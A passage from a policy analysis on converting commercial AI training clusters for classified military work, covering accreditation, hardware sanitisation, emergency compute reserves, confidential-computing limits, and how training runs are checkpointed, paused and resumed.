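2. Enclose the machines. Builders put up walls, barriers and alarms, and an accrediting official inspects the result. The time depends on the building. For the tents at Meta's Prometheus site, the owner would have to put up a new one.

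3. Isolate the network. Engineers remove the internet connections, install approved encryption devices and rebuild the management tools inside.

4. Clear the staff. In late 2024 a new top secret clearance took about eight months and a Secret one between four and five. The government can grant an interim Secret clearance within weeks, and a company can transfer people it has already had cleared.

5. Get the software approved. The 18 months that Stanley gave for the path to an ATO began with the first call for proposals, so the approval itself takes only part of that time. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a faster and more automated process, but its effect on AI systems is unclear.

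6. Test the system with harmless data, then connect it and let in the real data.

Several of these steps can run at the same time, so adding up their durations would overstate the total. Two finished projects give a better idea of it. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had spent 18 months putting GPT-4 on a top secret cloud for the intelligence agencies, work that included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. This is the closest known precedent for converting a training cluster to classified use.

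The other project started from a much better position because Los Alamos National Laboratory, a guarded nuclear weapons site with cleared staff, already owned the Venado supercomputer. OpenAI and the laboratory announced in January 2025 that they would run OpenAI's models on Venado, and the laboratory launched them seven months later. In a letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI's head of global affairs cites Venado as proof of the value of having machines in place before they are needed (Lehane 2026).

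Neither project took place under wartime pressure. A government in a hurry could waive some requirements, fly in cleared technicians and accept more risk. But even if it cut Microsoft's time by two-thirds, the conversion would take six months, which is longer than the 38-day air campaign against Iran.

A government doesn't have to convert the whole site, though. The cautious estimate for the Pentagon's busiest day in that war was at most 2,500 GPUs, or about 35 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which fit in one room. An owner could wall off that room with its own door, network and staff while the other 95% or more of the cluster kept training commercial models. This would be far cheaper than accrediting a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, and it would be enough for the language-model work that militaries did in 2026.

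### Handing the machines back

A company that lends its machines for secret work will want them back, and the rules make some parts harder to return than others.

An accelerator's main memory is easy to clear because it needs power to hold data. The NSA's rules therefore allow an operator to clear it by switching it off completely. Traces of the data can survive for seconds or minutes after that, longer in the cold, so technicians should wait before anyone else touches the machine.

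Solid-state drives keep their contents without power, and they spread data over spare areas that ordinary deletion doesn't reach. The NSA's standard method for disposing of drives that have held classified data is to grind them into particles of about two millimetres. Nvidia's own H100 server has ten drives, so a site with 100,000 GPUs in such servers would have 125,000 of them. At $1,000 each, replacing them would cost $125 million, or about 4% of the cost of the GPUs at $30,000 each. The delay in getting that many new drives might be a bigger problem than the cost.

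Operators can avoid most of this by removing the drives before the secret work starts. The servers would load their software over the network and keep all secret data in a separate, government-owned storage system. An operator could also encrypt everything on a drive from the beginning and destroy the key at the end. The National Institute of Standards and Technology accepts this method for many purposes, but the NSA doesn't normally consider it enough to release a drive that held classified data.

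GPUs, network cards, switches and the controllers that manage each server each have a little permanent memory for their built-in software, known as firmware. This memory rarely holds user data, but an intruder could hide something in it, so technicians would have to reload the firmware on every device and check it against a known copy. If chips fail during the secret work, the owner can't simply send them back to the manufacturer under warranty.

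### Borrowing from industry in an emergency

Two proposals would have the military borrow commercial machines in a crisis. They disagree about when the security work should happen.

In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis* (2026), Maj. Katherine Carroll, a Space Force officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that the military run classified work on GPUs in commercial data centers under predefined emergency conditions. The plan would rely mostly on software to control who can see the data and to ensure that none of it remains afterward. Carroll argues mainly on economic grounds that building enough secure capacity for a war would mean competing with private buyers for scarce chips, and that this capacity would sit idle between crises and might still be too small against China. Google already uses software separation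 to host sensitive unclassified government data, and Carroll would extend that approach to classified data.

Carroll accepts that software controls aren't foolproof, but thinks the risk may be worth taking if the military can retrain an important model in days instead of weeks. The proposal includes funding for research on how to process secret data without storing it permanently outside government control.

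The Special Competitive Studies Project proposes a Strategic Compute Reserve, under which the Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centers in peacetime and have them secured and certified, so that they could switch to classified work in a war. This would remove most of the months of delay without relying on unproven software. But someone would have to pay for walls, alarms and cleared staff at sites that may never do classified work, and the certificates would need renewing as the owners replace their chips every few years.

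Both proposals copy the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft to the military. According to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, the head of US Transportation Command can activate the fleet in three stages, with the defense secretary's approval:

| Stage | Occasion |
| --- | --- |
| I | Minor regional crises and disaster relief |
| II | A major war in one theater |
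| III | National mobilisation |

The military activates the fleet only if airlines don't volunteer enough aircraft. Airlines then have 24 to 72 hours to provide planes and crews, depending on the stage of activation. They keep control of their aircraft and may refuse a flight they consider too risky. In peacetime, military inspectors visit each airline before it gets a contract, and the Pentagon reviews its safety, finances and performance every six months. Airlines join because members get access to the military's ordinary passenger and cargo business. The Pentagon has activated the fleet three times, for the Gulf War, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan.

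The air fleet model suits computing in several ways. It would settle prices and priorities in advance, let a government take a small part of a cluster first, and give companies a commercial reason to join. The comparison is weakest on secrecy, because an airliner needs hardly any changes to carry soldiers and holds no secret data afterwards. The inspections are therefore the part of the model most worth copying, which favours the Special Competitive Studies Project's version. A government would least want to copy the right to refuse, given how quickly Microsoft cut off Unit 8200.

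If companies refused, the president could use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives him broad powers to prioritize and allocate industrial resources. An order could put military work ahead of commercial customers' work, but it wouldn't make a building any more secure for classified information.

The United States has mobilised computing in a national emergency once before, though for open research. The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium started in March 2020 and pooled machines from government, universities and companies. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) reports that the consortium had a working system for providing these machines within its first week. By October 2021 it had 43 members, more than 600 petaflops of computing power and over 100 supported projects. About 15,000 H100s would match that computing power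 if each ran at the double-precision speed reached per chip in Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer.

The consortium was fast because the machines already existed and the National Science Foundation already had procedures for reviewing proposals. Its members had no formal agreements with one another, so it could accept only work that researchers were free to publish. The council lists defense among the uses for which this model is inadequate. Staff had to work much harder than usual, and other science projects had to wait while the machines were used for research on the virus.

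The council wanted a permanent reserve with agreements, procedures and exercises in place before the next emergency. Progress since then has been slow. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates research on networking and computing, describes a pilot program office whose members include the Department of Defense, and lists a tabletop exercise in 2024 and a workshop in March 2025. IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025) summarises the exercise, in which experts discussed how to allocate federal computers during two hypothetical disasters. The exercise was useful practice in choosing between users, but it involved no secret data and no company's training cluster.

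### How much encryption can protect

Carroll's proposal depends on whether software and chips can protect classified data in a building where people without clearances work. The best available tool is confidential computing, which Nvidia has offered on its GPUs since the H100.

Ordinary encryption protects data on a drive or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt the data to compute with it. Confidential computing protects the data while the chip is using it. The server's CPU starts a virtual machine and encrypts its memory so that the data center's administrators can't read it. The CPU and GPU each produce a signed report of the firmware and settings they are running, a process called attestation. The agency checks the signatures before sending the key to its data. Everything that passes between the CPU and GPU is encrypted. On the H100, the data is unencrypted in the GPU's memory, but the chip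 blocks outside attempts to read it.

The cost in speed depends mainly on how much data enters and leaves the GPU:

- For ordinary language-model inference, it is small. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found a loss of less than 7% for most typical requests and almost none for large models and long texts. The study came from Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a similar 4–8% on H100s.

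- It rises sharply if the model or its stored text doesn't fit in the GPU's memory and has to move back and forth. *PipeLLM* (2024) measured losses of up to 53% and 88% for two models that had to do this, then recovered most of the speed by encrypting data before the GPU asked for it.

- Training on several GPUs can suffer most. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that each training step took eight times as long on average with four protected GPUs, and up to 42 times as long in the worst case.

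The last result is a problem for Carroll, whose main example is retraining models on thousands of GPUs. Newer Nvidia chips encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware, which should greatly reduce the slowdown, but Carroll's example involves far more than four GPUs. On the H100s and H200s that make up most of Colossus 1, software protection is practical for answering analysts' questions but probably too slow for large-scale retraining.

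Security researchers have also found ways around the protection. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to watch the traffic between a CPU and its memory and recover the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with these keys could convince an agency that it was sending its data to a sealed machine when it wasn't. The paper also showed that the attack undermines the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, because the GPU depends on the CPU's protection. Chip makers generally say that their designs don't defend against such physical attacks.

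Attackers can exploit other weaknesses without entering the building. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that an eavesdropper can often guess the topic of an encrypted chat from the size and timing of the data packets. Padding the packets makes this much harder. Leftover data is another risk when users share a chip. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits found that some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs didn't clear a small internal memory between programs, so one user could reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another. Nvidia's chips didn't have this flaw, and the other companies could mostly correct it with updates.

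Physical attacks matter most here because commercial sites, unlike classified ones, employ technicians without clearances. Confidential computing protects well against remote hackers and curious administrators, but poorly against someone with physical access to the hardware. An agency could compensate with locked cages, cameras and escorts, but it would then be doing part of the physical work that Carroll hoped to avoid. A sensible compromise would be to prepare a few rooms at commercial sites in advance and use encryption as a second layer inside them. The NSA already combines imperfect protections by accepting two independent layers of commercial encryption for classified data in transit and in storage, but it would have to extend that approach to data in use.

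A weaker security standard may be enough for secrets that lose their value quickly. The position of a launcher that will move within the hour needs protection for an hour, while an informant's name may need it for decades. An emergency rule could allow short-lived secrets onto commercial machines and keep long-lived ones off.

### Building government-owned centers

Under its AI Arsenal plan, the Pentagon would build several SCIF-accredited data centers at the same time and fill them with government-owned GPUs, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027. Stanley described three tiers to Congress. The last column again assumes 2 kilowatts per GPU.

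| Tier | Power | Purpose | Approximate GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, national | 100 MW or more | Training the largest models on classified data | 50,000 or more |
| 2, regional | 10 MW or more | Adapting models for one command or region | 5,000 or more |
| 3, tactical | Up to 1 MW | Analysis near the front, even without a network | Up to 500 |

A single regional center would have twice the capacity needed on the Iran war's busiest day, by the cautious estimate. Only training or a very large increase in demand would require a national center, which would still be much smaller than the biggest commercial sites.

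Government ownership solves the secrecy problem most completely, because the builders can meet the standard from the start and nobody has to wipe the machines for another customer. But Stanley said new infrastructure usually takes three to five years, and that the department would use industry's existing capacity while it built its own. AI Arsenal and the reserve proposals therefore conflict less than Carroll's warning against stockpiling suggests, at least for the first few years.

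OpenAI also supports dedicated capacity. In his letter, Lehane asks Congress for computing that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control", and compares it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI would benefit, since the government would need models to run on those machines. The comparison is imperfect because oil keeps for decades, while AI chips can be two generations behind after four years. Lehane partly acknowledges this by asking for computing that is "refreshable".

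Congress had not provided the money by late November. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", a wider heading that includes some contractor-owned capacity. It doesn't explain how this request relates to the $29.5 billion. All $46 billion was to come from a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports a $4.2 billion line for the same program elsewhere in the budget. That line also depended entirely on the package, and the program had received no money in earlier years.

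The package has shrunk or stalled at every stage. In July, House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defense instead of $350 billion (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). The House passed the budget resolution with the $60 billion by two votes, and the Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November elections. President Trump and his defense secretary asked for the full amount again on 12 November, before Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Rainey (2026) calls the full request a long shot in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*. A week later, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

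Some of the package may survive in the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of it there, and the items it highlights include munitions, missile defense, fighter aircraft and drones. The committee also objects to paying for lasting needs with one-time money, and notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation funds almost a year after they became law. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House spending bill requires scrutiny of data centers proposed for military bases. That could slow the national centers, which Stanley wants to place beside new power plants on bases.

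Borrowing would cost less, but it would still need a budget. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, writes that the Pentagon buys most AI software for its commands from the accounts that also fund training and maintenance, and that the Iran war had depleted those accounts. The White House's $87.6 billion emergency request in June included no money specifically for this software. Lackey has a financial interest because Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells such software, but the shortage was real, and the navy was already cutting exercises and flight hours.

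The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests a way to get secure sites without the government owning them. The government would help companies with energy and permits for clusters of at least five gigawatts if the companies protect them against China's best state-backed hackers. This wouldn't by itself qualify a site for classified work, but a cluster designed with strong security would need much less rebuilding later.

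### Bringing the models to secret networks

The Pentagon made its quickest progress in 2026 by moving models onto classified networks, which avoids moving secrets into commercial clusters. According to DefenseScoop, Stanley said in May that the Pentagon had recently signed agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on those networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection (a start-up that develops open-weight models), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, whose Claude had run in Maven during the war, was not among them.

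The agreements give the Pentagon a choice of models and suppliers, but they don't accredit any training site. They help with repurposing indirectly. SpaceX, Oracle and Amazon, which own the chips at three of the four largest American clusters, will now have more cleared staff and software that has already passed a military review. Converting a cluster would then mainly require work on the building and the network. Meta, which owns the fourth, has no such agreement.

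### China's civilian computing

China has broader legal powers over private property in wartime. Its National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since 2010, requires organisations and individuals to hand over equipment and facilities that the state requisitions, in return for compensation. The law covers trucks and warehouses as well as computers, and its drafters did not have AI clusters in mind.

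The government is also connecting the country's data centers. In 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan to link public computing sites under common standards by 2028, so that users can send work to whichever site has room. The program is civilian, but it would help a military run inference across many medium-sized sites.

Neither text is a plan for using civilian AI clusters in a war. The Chinese military's purchases suggest that it wants systems of its own. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen of the military's tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models, which any buyer can download and run on private machines. Legal power to take over a data center would not solve the secrecy problem. China's law on state secrets restricts connecting secret systems to public networks, so Chinese officers would also have to either isolate a civilian site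 first or trust software to keep their data separate.

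## How a training run is stopped, saved and resumed

Before a government can use machines that are training a model, the owner has to stop the run without losing its progress. Developers already know how to do this because something in a large cluster fails every few hours or even minutes, and they have to restart the run from a recently saved point. The same methods work for an ordered pause.

### What a checkpoint holds

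A checkpoint holds everything that affects the next training step:

- the weights;
- the optimizer state, which the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight (the most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent corrections and one of their squares);
- the position in the training data, so that the run neither skips nor repeats any text;
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the changes to the weights should be at each stage, and the run's current place in it;
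- the random seeds, the starting values from which the program generates its random choices.

The weights and their running averages account for almost all of the saved data. Many developers store each weight once as a 16-bit number for fast arithmetic (2 bytes) and once as a 32-bit number for accuracy (4 bytes), plus two running averages in 32 bits (8 bytes in total). That makes 14 bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 14 terabytes, which takes 14 seconds to save at one terabyte a second.

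Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, used 12 bytes per parameter for its 8-billion-parameter model, or about 96 gigabytes. The run's position in the training data takes up very little space. Marin explains in its account of a later 32-billion-parameter model that its software calculates the order of the training text from a formula, so it can find where it stopped without storing a list.

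### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes work whenever something fails. Suppose that a save takes S seconds, failures come F seconds apart on average, and the run saves every T seconds. Saving then takes up S/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs another T/(2F). The total is smallest when

T = √(2 × S × F).

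*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) describes Young's 1974 rule for how often to save, which Daly later refined to allow for recovery time. Young's rule sets the interval between saves at √(2 × save time × average time between failures). Three hours between failures is realistic for a large run. *TrainMover* (2024) gives 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for one on 16,000. If failures are three hours apart and a save takes 60 seconds, the interval is √(2 × 60 × 10,800), or about 1,140 seconds (19 minutes). Even a stop without warning would then destroy at most 19 minutes of work, and half that on average.

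*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives a version of the simple rule that includes recovery time. With a ten-minute recovery, it gives a checkpoint interval of 20.5 minutes, so the simple rule is good enough.

An operator with a few minutes' notice loses even less, because it can finish the current step, save, check that the files are readable and stop. A step took about 20 seconds in the largest test Meta has described, which used 98,000 H100s. That cluster has software to smooth abrupt changes in power use, so an operator may want to wind the machines down gradually.

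Restarting takes longer than stopping. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) measured restart times of up to ten minutes at this scale in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Opening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and the first training step took several minutes. Requesting all the machines again, if necessary, could add up to five minutes. A planned stop and restart would therefore waste perhaps half an hour of the cluster's time, in addition to the pause.

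### The record of interrupted runs

The best-known record comes from Meta's Llama 3, one of the largest training runs of its time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours, yet the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Operators planned 47 of the interruptions, almost one a day, mostly for maintenance and changes of settings.

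Other large runs did useful work for a similar or larger share of the time, but Meta's estimates for about 100,000 GPUs are lower. The percentages in the table are only roughly comparable because companies don't all measure useful time the same way.

| Run | Chips | Share of time spent on useful training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | over 90% |
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 GPUs | 97% |
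| Gemini 1.0 | TPU v4s in several data centers | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 TPU v5ps | 93% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |
| Meta, estimate with ordinary recovery | about 100,000 GPUs | 44% |
| Meta, estimate with its new system | about 100,000 GPUs | 80% |

The ByteDance figure comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which cites the company's own paper. Google reports in *Gemini* (2023) that it kept spare copies of the model's state in the machines' memory, so a run could recover from an intact copy without reading from storage. That raised the useful share from 85% to 97%. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) notes that Gemini 2.5's lower figure is for a larger run.

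Gemini 2.5's training run could also continue when a group of chips failed. The system moved the work to the remaining chips and ran at about 97% of its normal speed until the group recovered. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a delay of tens of seconds for each rearrangement, compared with ten minutes or more if the whole run had waited for replacements.

Meta's new system divides the cluster into 12 replicas, each with its own copy of the model, and restarts only the one that failed. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If each failure stops the whole run for 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes are useful. In the new system, the whole run stops for 3 minutes and continues with 11 replicas for the other 7, so the useful share is (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18, or 80%.

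That comparison is based on one full-scale test and a pessimistic failure rate. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes and, even with ordinary recovery, would do useful work about 80% of the time.

Most of these interruptions were short, and the same team resumed the run with much the same equipment. A pause of several weeks does not degrade the saved file, but it gives people more time to change the machines and software the file depends on.

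### Cutting training back to relieve the grid

Trials for electricity companies come closer to what a government would ask for, because someone outside the data center decides when it must reduce its work. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Phoenix in May 2025 that cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours at times of peak demand. The team ran jobs typical of commercial AI work and limited how much each could slow down, with limits ranging from 0 to 50%, and no job exceeded its limit.

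The software could slow the chips down, pause jobs or move them to fewer GPUs. Slowing a chip saves power but doesn't free it for anyone else. The event on 1 May is therefore more relevant, because the software met the target only by pausing and shrinking jobs. Each training job saved a checkpoint first. Colangelo and colleagues treated the overhead as negligible, since training jobs often run for days or weeks and such events are rare.

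A London trial tested faster and longer reductions in power use on 96 newer GPUs. Over five days, the grid operator and a research institute sent 22 requests containing more than 200 power targets, some without warning. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster met every target. It cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds in one test and held cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours in others. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed while the others slowed down or waited.

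Emerald AI, which makes the control software, led both trials. The trials were also small, and no job in Phoenix used more than 64 GPUs. When a cluster runs many small jobs, pausing some of them is easier than shrinking one job that fills the cluster.

Electricity contracts may soon make such cuts routine at large sites. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists long-term supply contracts that include cutting back machine-learning work. Georgia Power, a utility, has a 25-year agreement that lets it reduce the electricity it delivers to a planned OpenAI site at certain times (Georgia Power, 2026). The reduction could reach a gigawatt (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). So far this is only a promise, because OpenAI has yet to build the site. But an operator that can keep such a promise will have ranked its jobs by priority and practised giving up capacity at short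 notice. It could use the same arrangements to make room for military work.

### What can go wrong on resuming

Each chip in a large run holds only a piece of the model, so a run that resumes on a different number of chips has to divide the checkpoint differently. The batch of text for each step must also divide evenly among the chips. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model started on four groups of Google's TPU v5p chips and continued on three when spare capacity ran out. The original batch of 8,192 passages didn't divide evenly among three groups, so the team reduced it to 7,680. About 2,500 steps later, the team moved the run to a machine with older TPU v4 chips and restored the original batch size.

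Marin reports no lasting harm from either move. The run became badly unstable some 50,000 steps later, but the team traced this to the model's design. They went back to the checkpoint at step 80,000, added a stabilising calculation to the model and resumed. The model recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps out of 192,000. Marin's smaller model also changed from one type of TPU to another midway, and the team kept its optimizer state. Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* adds that interruptions didn't change that run's results by a single bit, although Google was promoting its own chips and software.

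Microsoft timed such changes on much smaller models. *Singularity* (2022) reports that moving a job or changing its number of GPUs took between 30 and 75 seconds for four of these models. For most models, running a job on half or a quarter of its GPUs took less than 3% longer than expected. Switching from Nvidia's GPUs to TPUs would be harder, because the two need differently tuned programs and round numbers differently. There appears to be no public record of a frontier run switching midway. An owner that gets its own machines back would not need to switch.

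**Changed software.** During a pause of several months, engineers may update the drivers, the libraries and the training program. A new version could misread an old checkpoint, or calculate slightly differently without any error message. To guard against this, engineers can store a copy of all the software with the checkpoint and, before resuming, repeat some steps that the run has already completed and compare the results. Meta uses a similar test to find faulty servers, with all sources of random variation turned off. Turning them off slows the program, but a few dozen steps should take minutes, or hours at most.

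Old data can cause as much trouble as new software. Marin's team corrected a program to exclude a file of test questions from the training data, but the cluster still held a copy of the data from before the correction. The model trained on the questions, which made its score on that test meaningless. The team also found that its method of shuffling the data was poor, and it repeated the last 32,000 steps to correct both faults. The repeated steps used 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the finished model's training.

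Many developers lower the learning rate along a curve that ends at a planned final step. A pause doesn't affect the curve, because the rate depends on the number of steps completed rather than the time elapsed. But if the owner ends the run early to make up for lost time, the model misses the final period of small changes. Developers can avoid this by keeping the rate constant and lowering it only once they have decided when to stop.

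The Marin team lowered the learning rate of its 8-billion-parameter model over a trillion tokens, then found that it had more time on the machines and raised the rate again over 2,000 steps. The model's error jumped briefly, then settled slightly below its earlier level. Those 2,000 steps used 25 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the whole run.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training to stop cleanly because stopping can leave rollouts half-finished. *Laminar* (2025) notes that a failed machine loses all its rollouts in progress, and that a single one can take hours to generate. The model may also be working in a live environment, such as a sandbox where it has already edited files. *Belayer* (2026) finds that ordinary recovery either discards the completed part of the rollout or has no saved point where the model's text and the environment match.

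An operator with notice can start no new rollouts and wait for the current ones to finish. That took 15 to 20 minutes per round in the case *SortedRL* describes, but could take hours for agents. An operator in a hurry can discard the unfinished rollouts, which wastes the work but doesn't damage the model. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) recommends saving the weights after every step, so that a restart never repeats rollouts from earlier steps.

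*Belayer* instead saves the complete state of each environment. If 100,000 sandboxes each use 185 megabytes, the amount measured for ordinary coding agents, the snapshots would total 18.5 terabytes, more than the checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. Storage that writes a terabyte a second would save them in about 19 seconds. A snapshot can't preserve anything outside the cluster, such as a website that changes or a login that expires, so the operator would have to restart rollouts that depend on these from the beginning.

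### Giving up part of the cluster

A government that needs only some of the chips can leave the run going on the rest. In Meta's full-scale test, each of the 12 replicas had 8,192 GPUs. When the team shut one down, the other 11 stalled for about three minutes, then continued at their normal speed per GPU. When the missing replica returned, it copied the current state from a healthy one and contributed nothing for one step. Its return delayed the run by about 100 seconds.

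One replica has more than three times the 2,500 GPUs in the cautious estimate for the Pentagon's busiest day in the Iran war. Meta could therefore have covered that day's language-model work by slowing the run by a twelfth. Meta's network also keeps all of a replica's GPUs in the same building, which makes them convenient to separate from the others.

A run that keeps half its chips trains at about half speed. If the government borrows the other half for 30 days, the run finishes about 15 days late. The developer can keep the batch size the same, which keeps the learning-rate schedule valid but doubles each remaining chip's work per step. If memory or software makes this difficult, the developer can halve the batch and multiply the learning rate by about 0.71, the square root of one half. Marin applied the same rule in the other direction when it moved to a larger machine, tripling the batch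 and multiplying the rate by about 1.7, the square root of three.

Salpekar and colleagues trained small models on 500 billion tokens using 256 GPUs, removing up to three replicas at a time for as long as 4,000 steps. Progress fluctuated, though square-root scaling reduced this. Given the same amount of training text, the models ended up about as good as those from uninterrupted runs. Nobody has published such a comparison at full scale, because few companies could afford to train a frontier model twice.

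Conventional training can waste chips that are available for only part of a run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides a cluster into groups, each training its own copy of the model. A central program combines their changes in the background without waiting for slow or missing groups. In one test, the number of chips doubled for part of the run and then fell back. The new method finished in 75% of the time that the smaller number of chips would have needed, which is the best possible result. Conventional training gained nothing from the extra chips, taking 102% of the time the smaller number would have needed.

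The test assumed the extra chips were at distant sites without reserved network capacity, so conventional training would probably do better within one cluster. The largest model Douillard and colleagues trained had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. If the method also works for frontier models, a government could borrow half a cluster by day and return it at night without wasting much of either half.

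The remaining chips may also be of different types. Douillard and colleagues trained one model on two generations of TPU, one up to 18% slower than the other, and varied the speeds by another 10%. When every group waited for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When the groups allowed only a short grace period for late results, the chips did useful work 100% of the time, and the model was about as good.

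A developer can reduce a run further only while the remaining GPUs can hold at least one complete copy of the model and its optimizer state in memory. With fewer GPUs, the developer might as well stop the run. A model with a trillion parameters at 14 bytes each needs at least 175 H100s, and several times as many in practice to leave room for working data.

### What to protect during a pause

The checkpoint is the most important thing to protect, and it is easy to copy. A 100-gigabit-per-second link carries 14 terabytes in 19 minutes, so the owner can send copies to two or three distant sites before it hands over the machines. The customers who lost data in Amazon's Bahrain region had kept it only there. No copy should remain on drives that the government may remove or destroy after secret work. The files also need encryption and strict access controls, because anyone who steals a checkpoint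 has the model.

The owner should also keep several older checkpoints, because a faulty chip sometimes produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the latest save may already be corrupted. Meta traced 37 interruptions on its 32,000-GPU job to such numerical faults in just seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had taken on enormous values. A list of suspect servers is therefore worth saving too, and the owner should test all the machines again when they come back.

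The training data must stay available in exactly the form the run was using. For a run like Llama 3's, this is about 60 terabytes of text.

Keeping the staff who understand a paused run is harder than saving its checkpoint. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that on most days one person kept that run going. Someone in that role knows which warnings matter and why the team changed a setting weeks earlier. Even without a pause, Marin's team accidentally left one of its safeguards off for several thousand steps, shortly before the run became unstable. A detailed log helps, and Marin published its own, but a developer would also want to keep the staff together, perhaps by giving them smaller experiments on whatever chips remain. If they leave for a competitor, their replacements may need weeks to learn how to continue the run, while the unfinished model loses value as newer ones appear.

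## What a pause costs

A saved training run can stay intact for years, but it loses value because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. After a long enough pause, the owner would do better to start again.

### When to resume and when to start afresh

Suppose a run needs C operations in total, and the owner pauses it when a fraction f is done. Finishing it takes (1 − f) × C operations, however long the pause lasts. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g a year. After t years, a new run could then produce an equally good model with C/gᵗ operations. Resuming is cheaper as long as

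(1 − f) × C < C/gᵗ.

C cancels out, and solving for t gives the longest pause after which resuming still makes sense:

t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g) years.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that g is about 6. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computing needed for a given result halved roughly every eight months, which puts g just under 3. The table also includes a much higher, disputed value.

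| Share of the run already done | Break-even pause in months, g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 15 | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 25 | 15 | 6.7 |

After a war as short as the 38-day air campaign against Iran, the owner should nearly always resume the paused training run. At g = 6, restarting would be better only if the run was less than 17% complete. After a 180-day war, the longest that Stanley wants the Pentagon to prepare for, the threshold is 59%.

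By the same formula, 38 days of progress at g = 6 make a fresh start 17% cheaper, so a delay of that length reduces the checkpoint's value by 17% of the cost of a whole run.

### How firm the rule is

The value of g is uncertain in both directions. The table's last column comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. A critic objected that its results span a very wide range and depend heavily on choices that shouldn't matter much.

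More recent data also show signs of faster progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This change can't be converted directly into a value of g, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that improvement in capability test scores did not speed up as much.

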